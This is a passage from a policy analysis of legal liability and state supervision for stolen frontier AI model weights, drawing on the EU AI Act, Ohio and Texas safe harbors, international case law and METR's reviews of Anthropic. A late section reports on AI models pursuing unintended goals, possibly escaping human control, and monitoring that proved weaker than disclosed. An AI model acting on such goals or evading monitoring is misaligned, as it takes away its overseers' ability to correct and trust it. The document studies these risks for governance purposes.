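Under Article 55 of the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, developers who comply with a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity duty. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested to support EU legislation. The presumption applies only as far as the standard covers the duty. A standard that addressed criminals but not intelligence agencies might therefore support a presumption only about the threat from criminals.

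Until a harmonised standard exists, a developer may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. This is weaker than meeting a standard, because only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance under the act. The EU's AI Office must also have found the standard suitable, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A developer may use other methods if it can show that they are adequate.

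These distinctions now have practical consequences because the AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. If a presumption applies, the AI Office would have to identify what the developer had got wrong; otherwise, the developer has to justify its own security. The presumption concerns the developer's obligations under the act, so it does not by itself defeat a hospital's claim for damages.

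### The safe harbors in Ohio and Texas

Ohio has gone further for breaches of personal data. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives businesses a defence to tort claims that blame a data breach on inadequate security. To use it, a business must prove that it maintained and complied with a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The defence covers only tort claims, so a customer could still sue for breach of contract.

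The frameworks named in the statute include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171 and SP 800-53, the FedRAMP rules for government cloud services, the Center for Internet Security's controls and the ISO 27000 family. Companies subject to certain federal laws, such as those on health or financial data, can rely on those laws' security rules. A company that follows the payment card industry's standard must also follow one of the general frameworks.

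These frameworks differ greatly in strength. A company in Ohio can qualify with SP 800-171 alone, which is only one item on RAND's list for SL3, or with ISO's less demanding standards. The statute partly compensates by requiring the security programme's scale to suit the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of the information, and the cost of better tools. The programme must also be designed to protect against "any anticipated threats", so following a framework may not be enough if the framework doesn't cover a known danger.

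A narrower Texas law, the Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025), exempts a qualifying business from exemplary damages, which courts award to punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas enacts liability shield from punitive damages for certain small businesses* (2025) stresses that the business is not immune from all liability. The victim can still recover losses caused by the breach.

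Only businesses with fewer than 250 employees qualify. Those with fewer than 20 need little more than password policies and staff training, those with 20 to 99 need a moderate set of controls, and those with 100 to 249 need to follow a full framework. The sponsor's statement in the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* explains that small firms often lack the lawyers or insurance to defend themselves. Scaling requirements to company size is sensible for a shop's customer records but would be a poor model for weights, because the danger does not depend on the company's size.

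Both laws concern personal data, so neither would help a frontier developer much after a theft of weights. They are useful mainly as designs that A could adapt.

### Does a theft prove carelessness?

On 15 July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the national tax agency's systems and published personal data online. The breach affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone would misuse her data. The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security.

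The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023) that a breach alone does not show that security was inadequate. The GDPR requires organisations to reduce the risk of a breach, and the judges saw no sign that its drafters thought anyone could eliminate it. But the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate (paragraph 57). The judges reasoned that if victims had to prove that the measures were inappropriate, their right to compensation would lose much of its effect.

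A certificate would not necessarily be enough. Under the GDPR, an organisation may use an approved certification as one element in showing compliance, but a national court has to examine what the measures were, how the organisation applied them and how well they worked in practice. The judges added that a court may not automatically accept an expert's report as sufficient proof (paragraph 64), although a recent review by an independent authority might make such a report unnecessary.

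The agency had also argued that it could not be liable for a crime by outsiders. The judges rejected this as a general excuse. They held that an organisation is liable if it made the attack possible by neglecting its duties, unless it proves that its neglect did not cause the damage.

The ruling on proof would help C's hospitals a great deal if A's courts applied it to weights, because the developer holds the access logs and test results. C itself would be worse off in an international court, because the International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden of proof in Pulp Mills.

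Depending on who the thief was, a theft can be good evidence of carelessness, though it is not proof. Suppose that 300 of 400 certified systems meet SL3, that assessors missed a serious weakness in the other 100, and that criminals succeed each year against 2 per cent of the sound systems and 20 per cent of the weak ones. That makes 6 thefts from sound systems and 20 from weak ones. If criminals steal from a certified system, the chance that it was weak is therefore 20 in 26, or about 77 per cent.

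Now suppose a leading intelligence agency attacks them all and succeeds against half of the sound systems and 60 per cent of the weak ones. It robs 150 sound systems and 60 weak ones, so the chance that a robbed system was weak is about 29 per cent, barely more than the 25 per cent before the theft. The figures are invented, but they show why a court should treat a theft by an ordinary gang as a strong reason to doubt an SL3 certificate, and a theft by a major state as a weak one.

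### When a state is exempt

The law of the sea has something like a safe harbor for states. Under Annex III, article 4(4) of the Convention, a sponsoring state is not liable for damage caused by its contractor's violations if it has adopted laws and taken administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for making the contractor comply.

In the Seabed opinion, ITLOS's Seabed Disputes Chamber found that these measures have two functions (paragraphs 119 and 217). The state must take them to make the contractor follow the rules, and taking them exempts the state from liability if the contractor breaks the rules anyway. The exemption adds little to a duty of effort, because a state that has done enough has not broken its duty. No treaty exempts A from liability for stolen weights, but A would hardly need an exemption if it had taken proper care.

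The clause gives much less certainty than Ohio's law because it names no framework. The Chamber declined to specify the measures and left the choice to each state, but said in paragraphs 228 to 230 that the measures must be reasonable and not arbitrary, and that the state must act in good faith and consider the options objectively. A could argue that SL3 was a reasonable choice, but it could not know in advance that a court would agree.

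A private contract with the developer would not be enough either. The Chamber required laws and administrative measures, partly because outsiders may be unable to see or enforce a contract between a state and a company (paragraphs 223 to 225).

#### Who pays if both were careful?

Suppose a stolen model does $60 billion of damage in C and the developer is liable but can pay only $20 billion. If A took all appropriate measures, nobody owes C's victims the remaining $40 billion.

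The Chamber faced the same gap in seabed mining. It had already ruled out strict liability for sponsors, and in paragraph 204 it rejected some states' argument that the sponsor should pay whatever the contractor could not. It found in paragraph 209 that customary law could not close the gap. A gap can also arise when the state was careless but its carelessness did not cause the damage. For weights, this could happen whenever a leading intelligence agency would have defeated better security too.

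The Chamber suggested that the International Seabed Authority consider a trust fund for damage that nobody else covers. Host states could set up a similar fund for model weights, with contributions that rise with the danger of each developer's models. The fund would have to be very large to cover the worst thefts, but even a modest one could pay for a few hospitals to restore their systems.

A full safe harbor in A's law would widen the gap, because the developer would no longer owe even the first $20 billion. The Convention requires states to ensure that victims of marine pollution can obtain compensation through their courts, and under paragraph 207 the exemption in article 4(4) does not excuse a state that neglects a direct duty like this one. This duty covers only marine pollution, but A would find it awkward to claim that it had taken all reasonable care to protect C while denying C's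 patients any remedy.

### Should A offer a safe harbor for weight security?

The main argument for promising legal protection to developers that meet a standard is speed. A developer has less reason to pay for SL4 if it doubts that SL4 will protect it in court, and such a promise could persuade it to act before A has the inspectors to enforce a mandatory rule. Insurers and investors would also know what to expect if the standard were named.

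The 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes such an incentive for companies that join a private regulatory scheme. Members would not face tort liability when users misuse their models. The paper also offers two weaker versions of this safe harbor. One would protect members only when the harm is below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. The other would replace the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims, though the paper acknowledges that some companies might not join for a presumption alone. It is unclear whether a thief running a stolen copy of a model would count as a user.

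*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes a different approach, which seems better suited to weights. A company could receive reduced penalties or immunity if it found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it, except in serious or bad-faith cases. This would reward a developer for finding a forgotten copy of its weights on an old server. An ordinary safe harbor gives the developer some reason not to look, because it might lose its certificate if it found the copy.

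Critics of safe harbors worry about box-ticking. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance. They conclude that AI companies should document how they deal with new dangers as well as whether they meet existing requirements. RAND's levels are particularly vulnerable to box-ticking, since completing the list of measures for a level does not guarantee that a company has reached it.

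Standards also go out of date. Ohio gives companies a year to adopt a revised framework, and Texas gives them at least that long. NIST published the second revision of SP 800-171 in February 2020 and the third in May 2024, so an Ohio company could have kept its defence until May 2025 by following a text more than five years old. A safe harbor for weights would need much faster updates, which would remove some of the certainty that makes it attractive.

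The most serious objection is that ratings can be wrong, especially while there is no agreed test for SL3. If a certificate excluded liability, the hospitals would bear the losses from every mistake made by assessors they had no part in choosing.

A should probably give certification a limited effect. The regulator could presume that a certified developer took enough care unless the evidence shows otherwise, and certification could protect the developer from punitive damages, as in Texas. The developer would still have to compensate outsiders if its security was inadequate. This gives developers less incentive to meet the standard than immunity would, but A can also require the security level directly, which Ohio's legislature did not do.

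### An SL3 certificate for an SL4 model

Suppose A requires SL3 for every frontier model, and in March assessors certify that a developer meets it. In June, tests show that the developer's newest model is far better at cyberattacks than open models, which would warrant SL4. The developer reports the results to A's regulator, but neither changes anything. In October a foreign intelligence agency steals the weights. Its copy leaks, and criminals use the model to shut down hospitals in C.

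| Effect of the certificate | Likely result for the developer |
|---|---|
| None, because liability is strict | It pays, up to any legal limit |
| Evidence of care | A court could well find it negligent, because the SL3 rule was about criminals and insiders and the June results showed that states would want the model |
| Rebuttable presumption | The hospitals can use the June results to rebut it, or argue that it never covered state agencies |
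| Safe harbor like Ohio's | It has a good chance of winning, unless the hospitals show that its programme ignored an anticipated threat |

Except under strict liability, the developer could also argue that the agency would have defeated SL4 security anyway. If the hospitals had to prove otherwise, many of their claims would probably fail. Under a rule like the one in the Bulgarian case, the developer would have to prove that its weaker security made no difference, which would be almost as hard.

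The certificate would help A much less, because it shows that the developer did what A required, and C's complaint is that A required too little. The more fully the developer complied, the clearer it is that A's rule was at fault. A knew in June that the model had become more dangerous but left the requirement at SL3, and that decision would be hard to defend as reasonably appropriate.

A would be in a stronger position if it had ordered SL4 in June, with a realistic deadline and immediate limits on who could access the weights. The October theft might then have happened despite reasonable efforts. The March certificate should also have stopped protecting the developer once the June results came in. To make this automatic, A could issue certificates that cover a particular model and class of attacker and that lapse when tests move the model into a more dangerous class.

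## What must a state keep doing after it has set the rules?

A certificate that lapses when a model becomes more dangerous is useful only if somebody keeps testing the model. In paragraph 197 of Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice treated such follow-up as part of due diligence. A state must adopt appropriate rules and also show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", which includes monitoring private operators. The state is responsible if it fails to take all appropriate measures to enforce its rules against a company under its jurisdiction. Country A could therefore breach its duty if it never checked whether anyone obeyed its law on model weights, even if the law itself was excellent.

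The Court sided with Uruguay on pollution but found that it had to go on monitoring the mill. It also held that Uruguay itself owed the river commission information, and that information from the mill companies could not take its place. That duty to inform came from the river treaty, so it does not bind A. A similar rule would still be sensible for weights, since a developer has obvious reasons to overstate its own security.

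### Supervision for as long as the weights exist

The Seabed Chamber of ITLOS said that laws alone may not be enough and that a state's measures may include machinery for "active supervision" of the contractor (paragraph 218). The measures should stay in force for as long as the contract does (paragraph 219) and cover duties that continue after exploration ends (paragraph 221). The state should also keep them under review so that they meet current standards (paragraph 222).

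For weights, the equivalent of the contract period is the time a developer holds the file. A company may keep a model's weights for years after withdrawing it from sale, so A's supervision should continue after customers lose access. It should also continue if the regulator loses its budget.

The Chamber refused to accept a private contract in place of law (paragraphs 223 to 226). The treaty clause expressly called for laws and administrative measures, but the Chamber also worried that outsiders could not verify such a contract. That concern does not depend on the clause's wording, and it is especially relevant to supervision. If A supervises a developer only through a private agreement, C cannot tell what A's officials may inspect or whether they have ever visited.

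### From a register to a penalty

The table turns these duties into a sequence for weight security.

| Step | What A does | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Know who holds what | Keeps a register of covered models, their holders and the location of every copy | A learns about a dangerous model from the company's launch announcement |
| Set the level | Assigns each model a security level and changes it when tests show new abilities | The developer chooses its own level |
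| Inspect | Visits without much notice, counts copies and tries out controls | Officials only read the company's documents |
| Test | Has authorised attackers try to reach the weights | The company chooses the date and rules out bribery and break-ins |
| Order repairs | Sets a deadline for each weakness and tests again | The next attack succeeds in the same way |
| Penalise | Fines the company, or stops it from training or running the model | The fine is cheaper than the repair |
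| Revise | Updates the rules after incidents and new research | The rules stay the same after attackers publish a way around them |

The register has to begin before training. Belfield proposes that companies notify the government of any planned training run above a threshold of computing power, commonly 10<sup>26</sup> operations when he wrote in 2024. Governments use computing power as a stand-in for capability because they often learn what a model can do only after it exists. A company could fail to notify the government, so Belfield would have auditors check usage reports from large data centres. One method is to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not solve its puzzle in time may be running undeclared training.

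A could also require cloud companies to identify their customers, keep records and report defined high-risk activity, which *From Compute to Coercion* suggests. This would help A find the companies that train covered models, but it would not show where copies of the models go afterwards. The register also needs to include copies that a developer gives to cloud providers or outside testers, since a thief can steal from any of them.

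Testing a company's security by breaking into its computers is normally a crime, so A's law would have to authorise the attackers and specify when they must stop. A few senior people at the company need to know about the test in case it starts to cause damage, but the guards and most of the security team should not be told. The attackers can try to steal a decoy, such as a file of random numbers as large as the real weights, so nobody has to move the real ones.

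Repairs and penalties must also be legally enforceable. The Chamber said in paragraph 239 that making the contractor's obligations enforceable is inherent in due diligence, and the river treaty barred both countries from making their pollution penalties less severe. Belfield suggests halting training runs that break the rules and making access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on compliance. Losing that access would probably hurt a developer racing its competitors more than a fine would.

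### How vigilant are governments now?

By these measures, the US government had hardly begun to supervise weight security in December 2026. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the phrase "police yourselves" to sum up part of its terms.

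The companies have since agreed to some dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

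This is fast for a new scheme, and an auditor who finds a serious weakness may do more good than an unenforced law. But the companies set the minimum standards themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments mentions the security of weights. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres other developers use, are not among the six companies.

The Seabed Chamber found a contract too weak a basis for supervision, and a voluntary pledge is weaker still because the government cannot enforce it. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", according to Stan's earlier report, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation.

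The president's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It is building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders told companies that delayed notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting. Without a deadline for notification, it will be hard to show that a company gave notice too late.

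Federal testing also depends on agreements with AI companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This testing covers what a model can do but doesn't assess how well the company guards it.

#### Reports after the event

American states have gone further by passing laws, though those in California and New York rely mainly on documents. As The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will also require frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours.

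Incident reports are useful for revising rules, but they are a weak way to discover a theft, because a developer cannot report a theft it has not noticed. A theft the developer has noticed may also go unreported in California, because SB 53, as signed in 2025, counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer could discover a theft in March and have no duty to report it under that heading until somebody used the model to hurt people in June, after the most useful time for warning C's hospitals had passed.

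New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. If SL4 cost $1 billion a year, as in the hypothetical example, that would pay for less than nine hours of protection. A company may well file a report to avoid the fine, but it would not build SL4 to avoid it.

Illinois's law comes closer to inspection. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits are real progress, but a developer may train and replace several models between two of them, so A would want extra inspections whenever a model moved into a more dangerous class.

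#### Powers and plans elsewhere

The European Union has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes a threshold of computing power, and the Commission publishes a list of models it considers to pose systemic risk. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, and require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in yearly sales could owe $1.5 billion, enough to affect a decision about security.

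These powers cover much of the sequence but leave gaps for weights. The Act's clause on evaluations covers access to the model, but does not clearly allow officials to inspect a data centre in another country or stage a test burglary there. The Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so a model that a developer keeps for its own research may be out of reach. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and its use of them is what matters under the Pulp Mills test.

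China is at the planning stage. In November 2026, its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Standards that broad could cover weights from training to deletion, which would fit the Seabed Chamber's view that measures should last as long as the activity. China's existing grading scheme for information systems also provides approved testers and regular assessments. But a promise to legislate does not amount to supervision, and other states cannot yet judge what the inspectors would look for.

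None of these laws clearly provides for government tests that simulate an attack on a developer's systems. This is the largest gap, because simulated attacks give the best available evidence of whether protections work together.

### What an outside reviewer can find out

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an independent group can learn without legal powers. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developer did not intend. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report.

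Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

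A regulator could use findings of this kind. A developer that is safe only because its models are weak may stop being safe when it trains the next one. Similarly, a developer may have avoided theft of its weights because its security is good or because no capable thief has tried very hard. Unlike a checklist, a reviewer can assess which explanation fits the evidence.

But Jurkovic and colleagues could not tell from a report whether the controls worked as Anthropic described. The part they reviewed is about misalignment and covers model weight security in less than a page of an appendix. Their review is therefore almost no evidence about whether Anthropic meets SL3. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, but a state could not base its supervision on reviewers whose findings the company can block.

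METR later got much better access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It wants evaluators to see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions instead.

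METR published the results in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. The reviewers saw more than in the earlier review, but readers had to take more on trust. A government could reduce this problem by requiring the company to give the redacted evidence to government inspectors.

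Deeper access also led to a disagreement that a state would have to resolve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. If A's law required a higher security level once models crossed such a threshold, the developer and its reviewer could disagree in good faith about whether that level applied. A would need to authorize an official to decide, and should probably require the stricter level until the official did.

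Reviews can also lead to corrections. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and expected the company to change the public version as a result. But revising a report is easier than repairing a data centre, and METR has no power to order either.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection to relying on audits, which is that talk of auditing and verifying may be premature. AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

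The objection is strong for the risk she discusses but weaker for weight security, where an inspector can at least check individual measures. A state could start by making developers describe their protections as checkable claims, such as "no more than 50 people can access these weights". It could treat any overall rating as an expert's judgement.

### Too few inspectors, and a new way in

Suppose A has five covered developers and wants to run a simulated attack on each of them every quarter, as Nevo recommends. If a team of ten people can run four exercises a year, the 20 annual exercises would need five teams, or 50 people. They would all need skills close to those of state hackers, and developers are hiring from the intelligence agencies where people with those skills work.

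A could manage with fewer by testing the most dangerous models every quarter and the others every year or two. It could also hire private testers, as long as they worked for the regulator, not the developer. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. A could not easily defend requiring SL4 by law while maintaining an inspectorate of three people.

Inspectors also create risk. If each person with access has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of helping a thief, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of 50 employees will do so in a year is about 5 per cent. Giving 50 inspectors the same access would raise it to about 9.5 per cent. But most inspections do not require that access. An inspector can watch an employee run a check, use a computer that belongs to the site, and leave all notes in the building.

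The findings are harder to protect than the weights, because a description of a weakness may fit on one page. A regulator that keeps such descriptions for every developer has a file that would be very useful to a foreign spy. Attackers have already shown interest in evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR (2026) used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

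A state should guard its records of inspecting a developer at least as well as it requires that developer to guard its weights. Once the developer has fixed a weakness and a second test has confirmed the repair, the state could delete the details and keep only a short record of the kind of weakness and the dates.

### Can A show its diligence without revealing the defences?

If A keeps everything secret, C cannot tell strict supervision from none. Secrecy can also be unfair to domestic companies. Nolan (2026) reported critics' concern that the White House's unpublished framework for evaluating models might give some companies a head start. A can publish the security levels, the attacker classes and the penalties it has imposed without helping a thief much.

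Useful statistics for A to publish would include how many serious weaknesses the attackers found across all developers, how long the repairs took, and how often the attackers still succeeded in the second test. These would be more informative than the number of inspections that found nothing, which could reflect either excellent security or lax inspections. With only a few developers, A might have to delay the figures or group them by year so that readers could not work out which company was vulnerable.

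Other governments would still have only A's word for the figures. Outside audits like those used in aviation could address this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee airport security. It keeps the detailed findings confidential but lets other member states see how fully each government carries out the main parts of its oversight. A similar team could examine A's register, its inspectors' qualifications and a sample of its repair orders. Because the team would assess the regulator, it would not need to know how to break into any particular data centre.

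A could also prepare for a dispute by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each confidential inspection report on the day its inspectors finish it. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that reveals nothing useful about the text but changes if anyone alters a single word. If thieves later took the weights and C sued, A could show the reports to the judges in private. The judges could check them against the published fingerprints and be confident that A had not rewritten them after the theft. This would show what A knew and when, but not whether the inspections were any good.

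A has a reason of its own to do this. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce naval orders because they were secret, and the International Court of Justice did not hold the refusal against it. But the Court said that an injured state may rely more freely on inferences from the facts when it cannot get direct proof because another state has exclusive control of its own territory. If A produced no inspection records after a theft, C could ask the judges to infer that A had never inspected.
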